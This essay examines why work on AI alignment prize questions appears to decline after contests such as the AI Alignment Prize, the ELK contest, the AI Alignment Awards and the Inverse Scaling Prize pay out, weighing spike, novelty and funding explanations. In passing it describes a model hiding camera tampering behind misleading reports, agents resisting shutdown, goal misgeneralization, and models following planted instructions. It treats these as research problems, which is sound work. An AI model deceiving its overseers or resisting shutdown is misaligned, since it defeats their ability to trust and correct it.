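# Why Research Interest Fades After Alignment Prize Payouts

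## The contests and what "fading" can mean

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems, especially future systems more capable than people, pursue the goals that people intend for them. Much of the field consists of open problems, and since 2017 several groups have run contests to draw more people to them. An organizer publishes a question, anyone may submit an answer, and the best answers win money. Many observers believe that work on a prize question drops off after the payout, the date on which the organizer announces and pays the winners. The evidence for that belief is thin and consists mostly of organizers' announcements and the forum comments beneath them.

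### Paying after the fact

A research prize is pull funding, which pays for completed results. Grants and salaries are push funding, which pays researchers in advance to do the work.

A prize shifts the risk of failure from the funder to the researchers. A grantmaker has to guess beforehand who will succeed, and Delaney points out in *AI safety prizes* that applicants often know things about their own chances that they cannot credibly convey. A prize funder only has to name the target and pay whoever reaches it. Delaney expects prizes to work best where nobody can predict the winner, where judges can easily check a solution (as with mathematical proofs), and where the publicity is good enough that people compete for reputation as well as cash.

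Entrants finance their own work with no guarantee of being paid, so poor or cautious researchers may stay out, and rivals have a reason to keep early results to themselves. Delaney doubts that anyone can yet describe in enough detail what a solution to the alignment problem, or even to a narrow part of it, should look like. Without such a description, a panel has to judge the entries, which takes up experts' time and tempts entrants to write what they think the judges like.

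Some organizers mix the two methods. The research organization ALTER offered $50,000 for the best contribution to a particular alignment research agenda submitted before October 1, 2023, and said it might also offer the winner a research job. Without such an offer, a prize winner has no further tie to the funder because the work is already done, whereas a grantee usually owes some months of work.

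### Three contests and their questions

The table covers three alignment contests, one of which ran for four rounds.

| Contest | Open for entries | Winners announced | Prize question | Entries | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | Nov 3 – Dec 31, 2017 | Jan 15, 2018 | Any new idea on aligning smarter-than-human AI | just over 40 | $15,000 (6 winners) |
| Round 2 | Jan 15 – Mar 31, 2018 | Apr 16, 2018 | Same | 37 | $15,000 (5 winners) |
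| Round 3 | Apr 16 – Jun 30, 2018 | Jul 15, 2018 | Same | 12 | $10,000 (2 winners) |
| Round 4 | Jul 15 – Dec 31, 2018 | Jan 20, 2019 | Same | 10 | $20,000 (4 prizes) |
| ELK contest | Jan – Feb 15, 2022 | Early 2022 | How to get an AI model to report what it knows | 197 | $274,000 (32 prizes of $5,000–$20,000; 24 honorable mentions of $1,000) |
| AI Alignment Awards | Late 2022 – May 1, 2023 | Jul 13, 2023 | Goal misgeneralization; the shutdown problem | 118 | $61,000 (7 final prizes of $5,000–$16,000), plus honorable mentions of $1,000 |

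The AI Alignment Prize ran on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. LessWrong's wiki page on the prize gives the total as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000. The organizers' announcements match the figures for each round, so $60,000 is almost certainly right. For the AI Alignment Awards, the organizers' results post gives the number of honorable mentions as five but lists six, one of them anonymous, so the grand total is either $66,000 or $67,000.

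The AI Alignment Prize had the broadest question. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organized it, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), funded it and made the final decisions. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) asked for novel ideas on how to give future smarter-than-human AI goals that match humanity's. Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and of any length. The contest excluded general AI research and work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems. The organizers had planned to pay out $5,000 but tripled that after seeing the entries, Slepnev reported in *Announcement* under his forum name, cousin_it (2018).

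Four years later, ARC, a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research, set a much narrower question called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* reproduces the plain version from ARC's report. In it, a model learns to predict what a set of cameras will show, and a planning program then picks whichever actions lead to the best-looking footage. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, so that the picture looks fine while something terrible happens out of view. The model's internal calculations would reflect the tampering, and the problem is to train the model to report it. This is difficult because a false answer that a human viewer would believe can score as well in training as the truth.

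Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants could win without solving ELK, but they needed a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far. During the contest, ARC could also publish a popular idea with its counterexample, which later entries then had to survive too. ARC offered a top prize of $50,000, but the largest it paid was $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*, and most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

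The AI Alignment Awards, with funding from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, posed two questions. One was how to prevent, or at least detect, goal misgeneralization, which occurs when an AI system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there. An example from the awards announcement is an agent trained to care only about its next ten steps that ends up optimizing over a much longer period.

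The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about. Elliott Thornley, who won the largest prize, offered theorems on why this is hard. Under fairly weak conditions, the more useful an agent is, the more situations there are in which it will want to prevent or cause its own shutdown. The organizers wrote that their main audience was people who had never done alignment research, and they did not expect newcomers to solve either problem outright.

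### Entries, entrants and the question itself

"Interest faded" can refer to at least three things: the number of entries per round while a contest is still running, what entrants do after the payout, and research on the prize question by anyone, including people who never heard of the contest. One of these can rise while another falls, and most of the available numbers concern entries.

Entries per round are easy to count only for the AI Alignment Prize, the only one of the three contests that repeated the same question under much the same rules. Counted from each round's announcement, entries fell from about 20 a month in round one to 15 in round two, 5 in round three and 2 in round four. These rates probably exaggerate the decline, because people submit close to deadlines and a longer round does not bring in proportionally more entries. For example, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK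 First Round Contest Winners* lists 30 proposals received before January 14, so roughly five in six of the eventual 197 arrived in the last month of that contest. Even by the raw counts, the AI Alignment Prize lost three quarters of its entries within a year, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019), in *Announcement*, gave slowing participation as their reason for closing it.

That series cannot show a drop after the money stopped, because the organizers were still offering prizes. Rounds two and three each opened with a promise of at least $10,000. The average amount the organizers ended up paying per entry rose from about $375 in round one to $2,000 in round four, but the number of entries still fell. The 2017 and 2018 figures therefore describe how much a live contest appealed to possible entrants.

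Entry counts are also only a rough guide to how much research was going on, even among people who were following the prize. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent four posts to round two, and the organizers accepted them as one entry. In the comments under the 2019 announcement, someone regretted the closure because they had missed round four and had meant to enter their unfinished submission in the next round, so no entry count includes that work.

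Learning what entrants did later requires following people instead of counting submissions, and the organizers have made that difficult, for understandable reasons. When an entrant asked for links to all the first-round entries, cousin_it declined, saying that much of the prize's value came from directing attention only to the winners. ARC described the main families of ELK proposals and left it to entrants to publish their own. The results post for the AI Alignment Awards covers the winning submissions and names most of the honorable mentions, but omits more than 100 of the 118 submissions. In every contest, then, the entrants an outsider can trace are mostly the successful ones, who were presumably the most likely to keep going with or without a prize, so any estimate based on them will understate the fading.

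Garrabrant, the best-documented entrant, wrote more over the same months in which the contest shrank. He won first prize in round one for a post on the different ways things go wrong when someone optimizes a proxy instead of the real goal. The draft had been about 20 percent written for months, and he said afterwards that he probably would not have finished it without the prize. He also said that finishing it got him writing in public and led to his later posts. He entered round two, and in round four he shared a first prize with Abram Demski for *Embedded Agency*, a long series of posts. This is one man's account, and alignment research was already his job, so it is weak evidence about the amateurs the organizers also hoped to attract. Another commenter in 2019 reported considering more work for the prize money and then doing none.

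The later contests have left even less evidence. Thornley ended his winning 2023 abstract by saying that he meant to keep investigating, but this shows only what he intended at the time of the payout.

An entrant can also drop the prize question but keep working in alignment, which makes it unclear whether their interest has faded. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, ARC ran its contest mostly to find people it might hire. By that standard, someone who entered, took an alignment job and never thought about ELK again would be a success, even though a tally of ELK papers would count them as a loss.

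The total amount of work on a question, by anyone, matters most for whether the problems get solved, but this measure depends heavily on how broadly the organizers framed the question. The AI Alignment Prize asked about more or less the whole field, so nearly all alignment research since January 2019 counts as follow-on work, including the 197 ELK proposals and the 118 submissions to the AI Alignment Awards. By this measure interest did not fade at all, but a question that broad can hardly fail the test, and the prize does not deserve credit for all of that work.

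Some later work can be traced more directly to a particular entry. David Manheim worked with Garrabrant to turn the winning post from round one into a formal paper within about two months of the payout, and planned a sequel. He then submitted the paper to round two, so it is both follow-on work from one round and an entry in the next, and the second round's prize money may have been part of the motivation. Another entry was an essay that set out a research agenda grounded in mathematical learning theory. Its author wrote under the 2019 announcement that without the prize the essay would probably not exist, or would have come much later. ALTER later attached its $50,000 to this agenda. We can't tell from this how many people worked on the agenda in between, but somebody still thought it worth paying for years after the contest closed.

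Counting later papers looks more feasible for a narrow question like ELK, but searching by title can miss relevant work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) kept working on ELK after paying its winners in 2022, and it opened another contest in 2026. ARC announced on its blog a later paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, which it described as an open problem central to its approach to ELK. The paper's title doesn't mention latent knowledge, so a title search for the prize question would miss it and overstate the drop in research.

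## The view that the drop is mostly the end of a temporary spike

The drop after a payout looks larger than it is when a search misses later papers or the comparison starts from the contest itself. A contest pulls a lot of work towards one deadline, so output was bound to fall once the deadline passed. Sceptics therefore treat the fall as poor evidence about interest and ask instead whether more people work on the question after the payout than before the contest opened.

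### Peak and baseline

If researchers produce 20 pieces of work on a question in the year before a contest, 200 in the contest year and 30 in the year after, their output has fallen 85 percent from the peak but risen 50 percent from the year before the contest. The rise comes closer to measuring the contest's lasting effect, because the fall mostly reflects the extra work done during the contest.

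Some of the 200 pieces may also be papers that researchers would have finished the following spring but hurried to complete by a December deadline. If ten pieces were moved up this way, the year after the contest would otherwise have had 40 pieces instead of 30, so its count understates how many people still cared.

The sceptic's use of a count from the year before as a baseline is also only fair if nothing else was changing. If a similar question with no contest went from 20 pieces to 40 over the same period, the contest question, which went from 20 to 30, ended up 25 percent below where it might have been. Alignment research as a whole has grown a good deal since 2017, so a flat baseline is almost certainly too generous to the contests. A proper test needs a count from before, a count from after and a comparison question, and nobody appears to have combined all three for an alignment contest.

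### The novelty effect

cousin_it, one of the organizers of the AI Alignment Prize, offered a version of the spike account in the comments under the 2019 *Announcement*. He wrote that novelty had brought many people to the first couple of rounds, that entries then tapered off, and that the organizers had no good ideas for making the contest grow. He thought ten times the money might work, but expected it to attract mostly bad entries.

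A sceptical commenter concluded that the organizers had been lucky at the start, and that the last two rounds looked like a reasonable steady state for a prize with that much money and prestige. The totals for those two rounds fit this view well, but the monthly rates fit it less well.

People also disagreed about where the number of entries was heading. One commenter argued that it should settle somewhere above zero, because each person's chance of winning improves as rivals drop out. An organizer replied that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, so prestige was the stronger draw, and a prize with fewer entries carries less prestige. If so, a shrinking contest would keep shrinking. Four rounds are too few to tell which view was right, and the organizers ended the contest before a fifth.

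Another commenter, who had felt discouraged in round two, attributed the same decline to discouragement. By this commenter's estimate, about 30 people, roughly the difference between the number of entries in the first and last rounds, had tried alignment research only because of the contest and gave up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. Novelty wearing off would produce the same decline, but people who came out of curiosity would have left whatever the organizers did. The discouraged entrants had some interest, which the contest itself helped to end, so their leaving is closer to a real loss of interest than to the end of a temporary spike.

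Another complaint in that thread was that the money mostly went to established people who would have done the research anyway. One reader had come to feel that entering wasn't worth the bother for this reason, and wrote that after the first round the contest had become a payment for the best recent alignment work, when its purpose should have been to bring about extra work. At least one other reader agreed.

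If the complaint is right, much of the research entered in the contest would have been done anyway. That research continues after the prize ends, even though the count of entries drops to zero. This is a rather bleak defense of the contest, because it explains away the drop in interest by implying that the contest did little to raise it.

Another commenter in the thread defended paying top researchers in the early months. The commenter conceded that these payments waste money on their own, but said their purpose is to change what other people expect. Capable newcomers would need to see a steady stream of rewards before putting in the effort to compete, which could plausibly take more than a year. The AI Alignment Prize accepted entries for about 14 months. By this reasoning, it closed around when the extra work might have begun to arrive, so its entry figures can't show whether that work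 would have come.

The best evidence against the complaint is Vanessa Kosoy's essay on the learning-theoretic agenda, which probably would not exist, or would have come much later, without the prize. Kosoy explained that she is usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, partly on principle and partly as a matter of motivation, and that the prize made a different kind of essay seem acceptable. In hindsight, she thought the essay had been worth her time regardless of the prize.

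This is an example of counterfactual work, meaning work that would not have been done without the contest, so it counts against the idea that the contest merely relabelled existing research. It is weaker evidence against the spike account as a whole, because Kosoy's second possibility, a long delay, is the borrowing described above. She was also a winner looking back on her own success.

### Posts about eliciting latent knowledge

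ELK is the prize question whose posts are easiest to count, because LessWrong's users tag posts by subject. As of June 2026, LessWrong listed 109 posts under its ELK tag. The table includes all of them, sorted by date, regardless of length or quality.

| Period | Posts | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 14–31, 2021 (before the contest) | 3 | too short to say |
| Jan 3 – Mar 9, 2022 (contest announced to results posted) | 17 | about 8 |
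| Rest of 2022 | 39 | about 4 |
| 2023 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 11 | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 2026, to June | 5 | about 1 |

The annual number of posts fell 64 percent from 2022 to 2023, and by 2024 it was 80 percent below its 2022 level. It has not fallen further since. A temporary spike should end in a sharp drop and then level off, whereas a real loss of interest should continue towards zero, so the flat stretch since 2024 favors the view that the drop was mostly the end of a spike. But few posts remain, and two authors wrote six of the 14 in 2025. Three of those six concern obstacles in ARC's own research agenda.

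The baseline is harder to establish, because there is no year before the contest to compare with, at least under the problem's present name. The first post on the list is ARC's own report of December 14, 2021, and ARC announced its prizes 20 days later. EleutherAI's project page credits Paul Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem in that report. Every later year therefore counts as a rise from almost nothing. The problem was also new when the contest began, so some of the people posting in February 2022 presumably did so because it interested them, and would have posted without a prize.

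Three of the 17 posts in the contest row are ARC's announcements. Some entrants published their proposals only after the results, including one on March 14 and another on March 28, so part of the contest's output falls in the row below. Most entries never became posts. Comparing the 197 proposals that ARC received with the 20 posts of 2023 gives a fall of 90 percent, whereas counting posts in both years gives a fall of 64 percent. The first comparison is unfair because it mixes entries with posts, but it is an easy mistake to make when the organizer's total is the only number available.

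Posts also did not decline smoothly during 2022. There were 24 in the first three months, nine in each of the next two quarters and 14 in the last, eight of them in December. Half of the December posts deal with *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a paper by Burns, Ye and colleagues that proposed a way to identify knowledge in a language model without using labelled answers. At least six of the 20 posts in 2023 mention the paper or its method in their titles. This new result therefore did much to sustain interest in the topic after the contest money had gone, and nothing in the list connects the paper to the contest.

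Tags are not a reliable count either. A copy of the ELK list from May 2025 held 100 posts, and the nine added since then all have later dates. The totals for earlier years are therefore stable, but nobody has been adding older posts that the taggers missed. They missed *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, from EleutherAI, a research group separate from ARC. Its researchers trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and found that these could usually recover what the model knew even when its answer was false. The paper is clearly follow-on work and includes 12 new datasets for other people to use, but the table doesn't count it.

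The table also doesn't adjust for the total number of posts on LessWrong. If users posted much more in 2025 than in 2022, ELK's share of their attention fell further than these figures suggest.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize differed in that relevant work on its question already existed. Language models usually get better at a task as they get larger. Inverse scaling is when larger models do worse, and the organizers wanted examples because these may reveal where training encourages behavior that people don't want. In one winning task, models had to repeat a sentence containing a small error. Smaller models typically copied it correctly, while larger ones failed more often, perhaps because they predicted the usual wording more strongly.

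The contest ran from June 27 to October 27, 2022. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports 50 submissions in the first round and 49 in the second. There could still have been a novelty effect, because first-round entrants could improve their submissions and send them in again. The organizers' results post, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, puts the number of unique submissions at a little over 80. If the first 50 were all different, only about 30 in the second round were new, which would be a fall of roughly 40 percent.

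The organizers had offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000, for a possible total of $250,000. They awarded 11 third prizes, worth $55,000 in total, and no larger prizes because, according to McKenzie and colleagues, no submission met the criteria. Many of the tasks showed inverse scaling but gave too little evidence that the failure would matter in the real world.

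How much work came before the contest depends on which papers one counts. McKenzie and colleagues found inverse scaling in many other papers, though it was seldom the central topic. Lin and colleagues, for example, had shown that larger models gave fewer truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Carlini and colleagues had found that models ten times larger memorized roughly 19 percent more of their training data. The later papers would therefore look like modest growth in a count of all papers that report some inverse scaling, which starts well above zero, but like a boom in a count of papers mainly about inverse scaling, which starts close to zero.

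Follow-on work came quickly. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) first appeared in November, the month after the contest closed. It found that on six of the 11 winning tasks, performance fell as models grew but recovered once they were large enough. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made the trend U-shaped or flat on every task that had shown inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues write that the prize tasks helped drive this discovery. They also discuss a 2023 paper by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, who swapped the meanings of two built-in Python functions and found that larger models did worse with the change.

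Research on the topic continued in 2025 in an altered form. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, by Gema and colleagues, presented tasks on which models gave worse answers the longer they reasoned. The original prize question asked only about model size, so whether this counts as follow-on work depends on how strictly one reads that question.

The U-shaped result also suggests that a drop in papers may be a reasonable response to evidence. If performance recovers in the largest models without intervention, researchers have less reason to keep looking for tasks they do badly on. The question stayed partly open, though, because on one winning task, which tested whether models could be made to follow instructions planted in later text, performance improved with size at first and then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues took the reversals in both directions as a reason to distrust any trend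 measured on smaller models.

No yearly count of posts or papers has been found for inverse scaling, goal misgeneralization or the shutdown problem, though one may exist. The evidence on these topics is a handful of papers, which can show that work continued but not whether it rose or fell.

Anyone making such a count would also have to decide where one topic ends and the next begins. McKenzie and colleagues describe one of their winning tasks as a form of goal misgeneralization. In that task, larger models round a number to the wrong kind of precision. LessWrong's ELK list includes a post called "Goal-misgeneralization is ELK-hard", dated June 10, 2023, after the AI Alignment Awards stopped taking entries and before they paid the winners. A post prompted by one contest can easily be counted toward another.

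### Topics after scientific prizes

Research on scientific prizes has the long baselines and comparison groups that the alignment contests lack. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) links 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. It matches each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had not won a prize. In the ten years before the prize, the prizewinning and matched topics grew at statistically indistinguishable rates on six measures, including papers, citations and newly arrived scientists.

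For each year after the prize they then calculated

Δ = ln(Y) − ln(Y′),

where Y is, say, the number of papers on the prizewinning topic and Y′ is the average for its matched topics. A value of zero means no difference. After ten years the value for papers was 0.335, which corresponds to e^0.335 − 1, or about 40 percent more papers than on the matched topics. In the hypothetical case above, with 30 pieces of work against 40 on the comparison question, Δ would be about −0.29, which is the 25 percent shortfall.

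Prizewinning topics also gained 37 percent more new entrants than their matches and 47 percent more of the discipline's most cited scientists, and they kept 55 percent more of the scientists already working on them. The gap opened in the year after the prize and was still growing ten years later. Sixty percent of the prizewinning topics outgrew their own five matches, so the gap was not due to just a few very successful topics. Among 2,853 topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, funding stayed level before and after the prize, so extra grant money does not seem to explain the growth.

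Jin and colleagues describe this only as an association. Prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to take off, and matching on past growth cannot rule that out.

Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart's *Status Spillovers* (2018) examined papers much closer to the winners' work and found a loss. They studied 393 American life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) had appointed as investigators, a prestigious mid-career honor. For each of the winners' recent papers, an algorithm used by the PubMed database picked out an average of 27 earlier papers by other scientists on closely related subjects. They compared each of these neighboring papers with an unrelated one from the same journal issue.

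The two groups had almost identical citation trends until the appointments. Afterwards the neighboring papers received about 7 percent fewer citations a year than the comparison papers, and the gap never closed. The effect was strongest for the newest neighboring papers and absent for those at least seven years old at the time of the prize. Papers by the winner's existing collaborators did not show the decline.

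Reschke and colleagues suggest that a prize can make a contested area look settled or like the winner's territory, so other researchers keep their distance. They suspected that winners did not simply take their neighbors' citations, because *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) had found that an HHMI appointment gave the winners' own earlier papers only a small, short-lived boost. In support of this, the neighbors' loss of citations from papers in the same narrow area was more than two and a half times the loss from papers outside it.

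These results are compatible. Jin and colleagues counted new papers and new people across a whole topic, while Reschke and colleagues counted citations to old papers closely related to the winner's. A topic can attract newcomers who cite the winner, or one another, and neglect those older papers. For a prize question, the nearest equivalent of the neglected papers might be the losing entrants' ideas, though nobody has measured whether those ideas are neglected.

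There are good reasons to doubt that the 40 percent figure, which would support the sceptics, carries over to alignment contests. Most recognition prizes don't take submissions, so they don't produce a burst of entries that later subsides. Jin and colleagues also linked a prize to any topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers. Such topics are already established, whereas ELK had been public under that name for less than three weeks when its contest opened. Contest organizers usually choose a question because progress on it has been lacking, while a committee that honors past work can choose a topic where progress is visible.

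The awards also differ in prestige. Members of the US National Academy of Sciences make up nearly all of the HHMI selection committee, while cousin_it thought the AI Alignment Prize offered little prestige or money. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* separates purely honorary awards from a growing class, such as the MacArthur fellowships, that are meant to pay for the winner's future research. The alignment contests mostly did not pay for future research.

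Other similarities between alignment contests and scientific prizes suggest, if the analogy holds at all, that a contest could leave its question better off in the long run. Jin and colleagues found that growth was greatest after prizes that rewarded recent work, belonged to one discipline and came with money, all of which are true of an alignment contest, though the money added only 1.9 percent to the growth in citations. Reschke and colleagues found that in roughly the least-cited fifth of fields, a prize increased the attention paid to neighboring work, apparently because it helped make an obscure field respectable. Alignment in 2018 was arguably that kind of field. The few years since the payouts would be too short to see such a benefit. Jin and colleagues followed each topic for ten years after its prize, and for ELK that period ends in 2032.

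## One payment and no follow-on grant

Another explanation is that the drop is real and results from how prizes pay researchers. A prize pays for an answer the entrant already has. After the payout, another year of work on the same question earns nothing, so a winner who needs an income has to find other paid work, which will often be on a different topic.

The size of the prizes makes this plausible. At $60,000 a year, a modest salary for an American researcher with a doctorate, $5,000 covers one month and the $20,000 that ARC paid for its top ELK proposals covers four. ARC's entire spending on ELK prizes would have employed four or five people for a year. The AI Alignment Prize gave out the equivalent of one such salary in 17 awards over 14 months.

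Alexander Turner won two of those awards, $2,500 in round three for work on limiting an AI system's side effects and $7,500 in round four. In the comments under the 2019 *Announcement*, he wrote that he had no research funding during the school year, so he spent some of his time as a teaching assistant.

A quick 2023 assessment by Rethink Priorities compared very large alignment prizes with salaries. Its author argued that salaries buy something close to full-time work, whereas a prize might buy ten hours of optional attention that could lead to more. The author's middle guess was that a $1 billion prize would attract about 175,000 hours of research, at roughly $5,700 an hour. In an optimistic case, which the author gave a 5 percent chance, a $100 million prize would attract 1.75 million hours, at about $57 an hour. The salary above works out at $30 an hour. The prize estimates are very rough,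 because the author spent only about 16 hours on the project and scaled the figures from a guess about the Millennium Prizes in mathematics. They also don't account for prize funders paying nothing for unsuccessful work.

### Prize money per entry

If money drives the work, entries should rise and fall with the money on offer. The simplest measure of that money is the total paid divided by the number of entries, which equals the share of entries that won multiplied by the average award per winning entry.

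| Contest | Entries | Share that won money | Average award | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | about 40 | 15% | $2,500 | $375 |
| Round 2 | 37 | 14% | $3,000 | $405 |
| Round 3 | 12 | 17% | $5,000 | $833 |
| Round 4 | 10 | 40% | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| ELK contest | 197 | 28% | $4,900 | $1,390 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 10% | $5,500 | $560 |

The ELK and AI Alignment Awards rows include honorable mentions. As entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell, the money per entry rose more than fivefold, so the sum on offer cannot explain the drop by itself.

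The organizers paid between $10,000 and $20,000 in every round, so most of that rise in each entry's share came from fewer people entering. The figures don't show what would have happened if the organizers had raised the prizes and advertised the increase, but they do rule out the simplest money explanation, that people left because the pay got worse.

Entrants also could not know a round's payout per entry until the round was over. Their best guide was the previous round's payout, which was $375 per entry before round two, $405 before round three and $833 before round four. These figures also rose, but entries in those rounds fell from 37 to 12 to 10.

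The average payment also combines entrants with very unequal odds. Four in ten entries won something in round four, but the winners included Garrabrant and Demski, who already did alignment research for a living. A newcomer's chances were presumably much worse, and may have fallen from round to round as the standard of the winning work rose. A newcomer's expected payment could have shrunk while the average grew, and nobody can calculate it from the published totals.

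By a rough calculation, entering was a poor bet for anyone who had to give up paid work. If an entry cost a month's pay, $5,000 at the salary above, and had a one-in-six chance of winning, the prize would have to be $30,000 to break even, and more for anyone who dislikes risk. No contest in the table had an average award above $5,500. If an entry instead took 27 hours, one commenter's guess for a different contest, round one paid about $14 an hour on average and round four about $74, though most entrants got nothing.

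Entries to the ELK contest picked up after ARC paid its first winners. ARC awarded $70,000 for the 30 proposals it received before January 14, 2022, or about $2,300 each. If the final total includes that money, the other 167 proposals shared $204,000, or about $1,200 each. Many of the later proposals may already have been in progress. But one early winner, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, commented under the contest rules that the award made them want to try harder at ELK. That payment encouraged more work, though it came while there were still prizes to win.

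### Expected income

Defenders of the money explanation can reply that people respond to the income they expect, and that a single round's payout is a poor guide to that income. Someone deciding whether to spend a year on alignment wants to know whether anybody will pay for the result at the end. In the AI Alignment Prize, the organizers opened each new round on the day they paid for the last one. The longest round lasted five and a half months, and nobody had promised another.

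The commenter who had defended the early payments to top researchers also proposed that organizers commit in advance to running a prize for a substantial length of time. The commenter wrote that people would think differently if they were confident of a reward for an idea that took six months to develop, but acknowledged that this would require a lot of money and trust.

Another reader, who was working on a doctorate, had been looking forward to entering later, when they hoped to have more worth writing up. The recognition and a little prize money would have been extra motivation to finish. The closure removed a reward they had expected, although they had never received any money. This is one account, and the person clearly wasn't relying on the prize money to live.

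The most ambitious proposal in that discussion was a prize, or several combined, large and regular enough that a productive safety researcher could expect to make a living from them. The commenter who suggested it thought prizes might work only past some such tipping point. The funder would pay whenever an advance met a subjective threshold, instead of in fixed rounds, and could move the threshold with the budget and the quality of the work. The commenter later suggested two separate prizes, a conventional award to raise the field's prestige and another to support people who could not get funding elsewhere. The second would deduct any salary, grants or other prizes the recipient had already received for the work.

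Supporting ten people this way at $60,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, about 12 times what the AI Alignment Prize spent annually. Slepnev predicted that a similar increase, to ten times the money, would mostly attract bad entries. He also wrote that people usually won't work for a chance of money unless the sum is "stupidly large", which would create other problems. He preferred to offer more prestige, but said this was hard without already having some. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* likewise lists lack of prestige and the demands on the organizers' time as the bottlenecks, and does not list money.

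Nobody tested Slepnev's prediction on the same question. ARC later spent more than four times as much on its ELK contest as the AI Alignment Prize had spent in total, and said the number and quality of the proposals surprised it. Twenty-eight percent of the ELK proposals won money, compared with 15 percent of the entries in round one of the AI Alignment Prize. This is only mild evidence against Slepnev, because ARC judged by a different standard and most of the proposals covered ideas it had already considered.

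The AI Alignment Awards advertised prizes of up to $100,000, though the organizers warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. A researcher helping to run the Inverse Scaling Prize commented that the combination of so much money, subjective criteria and judges from a small, insular community would look fishy to established researchers. If so, larger prizes could drive away some of the people best placed to do the work. The largest prize paid was $16,000, so anyone planning their income around contests would have to allow for a gap between the advertised maximum and the actual payouts.

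Expected income better explains why there were few entries than why the number fell. Each time the organizers paid on schedule and opened another round, potential entrants had more reason to believe the prize would last, yet fewer entered. Expected income could still explain the decline if people saw entries falling and guessed that the contest would close, but no entrant seems to have said so.

### Seed money and milestones

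Peter Wildeford's *Notes on how prizes may fail* (2022) lists reasons a prize that looks generous may still attract little work. The expected value is often too low. Even when it isn't, people aren't risk-neutral about their personal finances, and shouldn't be, and many don't have the savings to support themselves until the organizer pays. Entrants also risk doing good work that the judges assess in an unexpected way.

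He advised organizers to calculate a participant's expected value and set the prize accordingly. They could also assess people or teams beforehand and give the promising ones start-up money to attempt the prize. Smaller payments at milestones would reduce the risk, as would many small awards for good attempts. Delaney reached a similar conclusion about combining advance payment with prizes, for the same reason. In the replies to Wildeford, one person said they had briefly considered entering several contests but never entered one, partly because they couldn't gamble with their own finances.

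An organizer who pays in advance has to predict who will succeed, as a grantmaker does. The organizer could limit the loss from a bad guess by giving small advances to many people. ARC came closest to this in the ELK contest, with its $1,000 honorable mentions and early round of awards, but it paid for proposals people had already written.

ARC Prize (2026), an AI reasoning benchmark contest unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, has introduced milestone payments. At the first milestone, it awarded $37,500 for the best open-source solutions as of June 30, while the main competition was still running. Milestones are easier to run there because entries get a score. In an alignment contest, someone has to read and judge unfinished work, and entrants who lose at the first milestone may leave sooner.

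One commenter in the 2019 discussion, apparently one of the organizers, came to think that a competition was entirely the wrong approach. The commenter wrote that beginners need gradual rewards, so a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring, something like a small grant, might work better than a single high-stakes payment.

### What winners could get afterwards

The terms of the three main contests included no money for winners to continue their work. The AI Alignment Prize offered winners the prize money and, until January 2019, the chance to enter again. The Alignment Research Center promised ELK entrants feedback on rough outlines. After the deadline, it invited people to email promising proposals, for which it "might consider" a prize.

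The best follow-on in the ELK contest was a job, since ARC ran it mostly to find people to hire. But according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, ARC had two people at the time, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. It awarded 32 prizes, so most winners could not have expected a position. At least one, Jacob Hilton, later joined ARC. ALTER made the offer more explicit. The title of its 2022 announcement, as listed in the EA Forum's *Prizes and contests*, promised a "fast track to alignment research" along with the prize.

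The AI Alignment Awards results post doesn't mention further support for the winners, and the contest's budget left little money for it. Open Philanthropy gave the organizers $75,000 over a year and a half for what it describes as a contest on the shutdown problem. If that money covered both of the contest's questions, the $66,000 or $67,000 in awards used up nearly all of it. If it covered only the shutdown problem, for which the awards came to $43,000, up to $32,000 was left for everything else, including running costs.

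Some winners needed a follow-on grant less because they already had jobs. The four researchers who won $6,000 from the AI Alignment Awards for using language models to write tests of other models did that work at the AI company Anthropic. One of them, Ethan Perez, had advised the contest, so the organizers divided the money among the other three. For employed winners like these, the prize was a bonus, so any later loss of interest needs another explanation.

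Others pieced together an income from several sources, or tried to. Thane Ruthenis won an ELK prize in 2022, worth at least $5,000, and then $11,000 from the AI Alignment Awards in 2023. The two awards, which make him one of the most successful entrants in these contests, came to at least $16,000 over about a year and a half. That is some way short of what the 2019 commenter meant by making a living from prizes.

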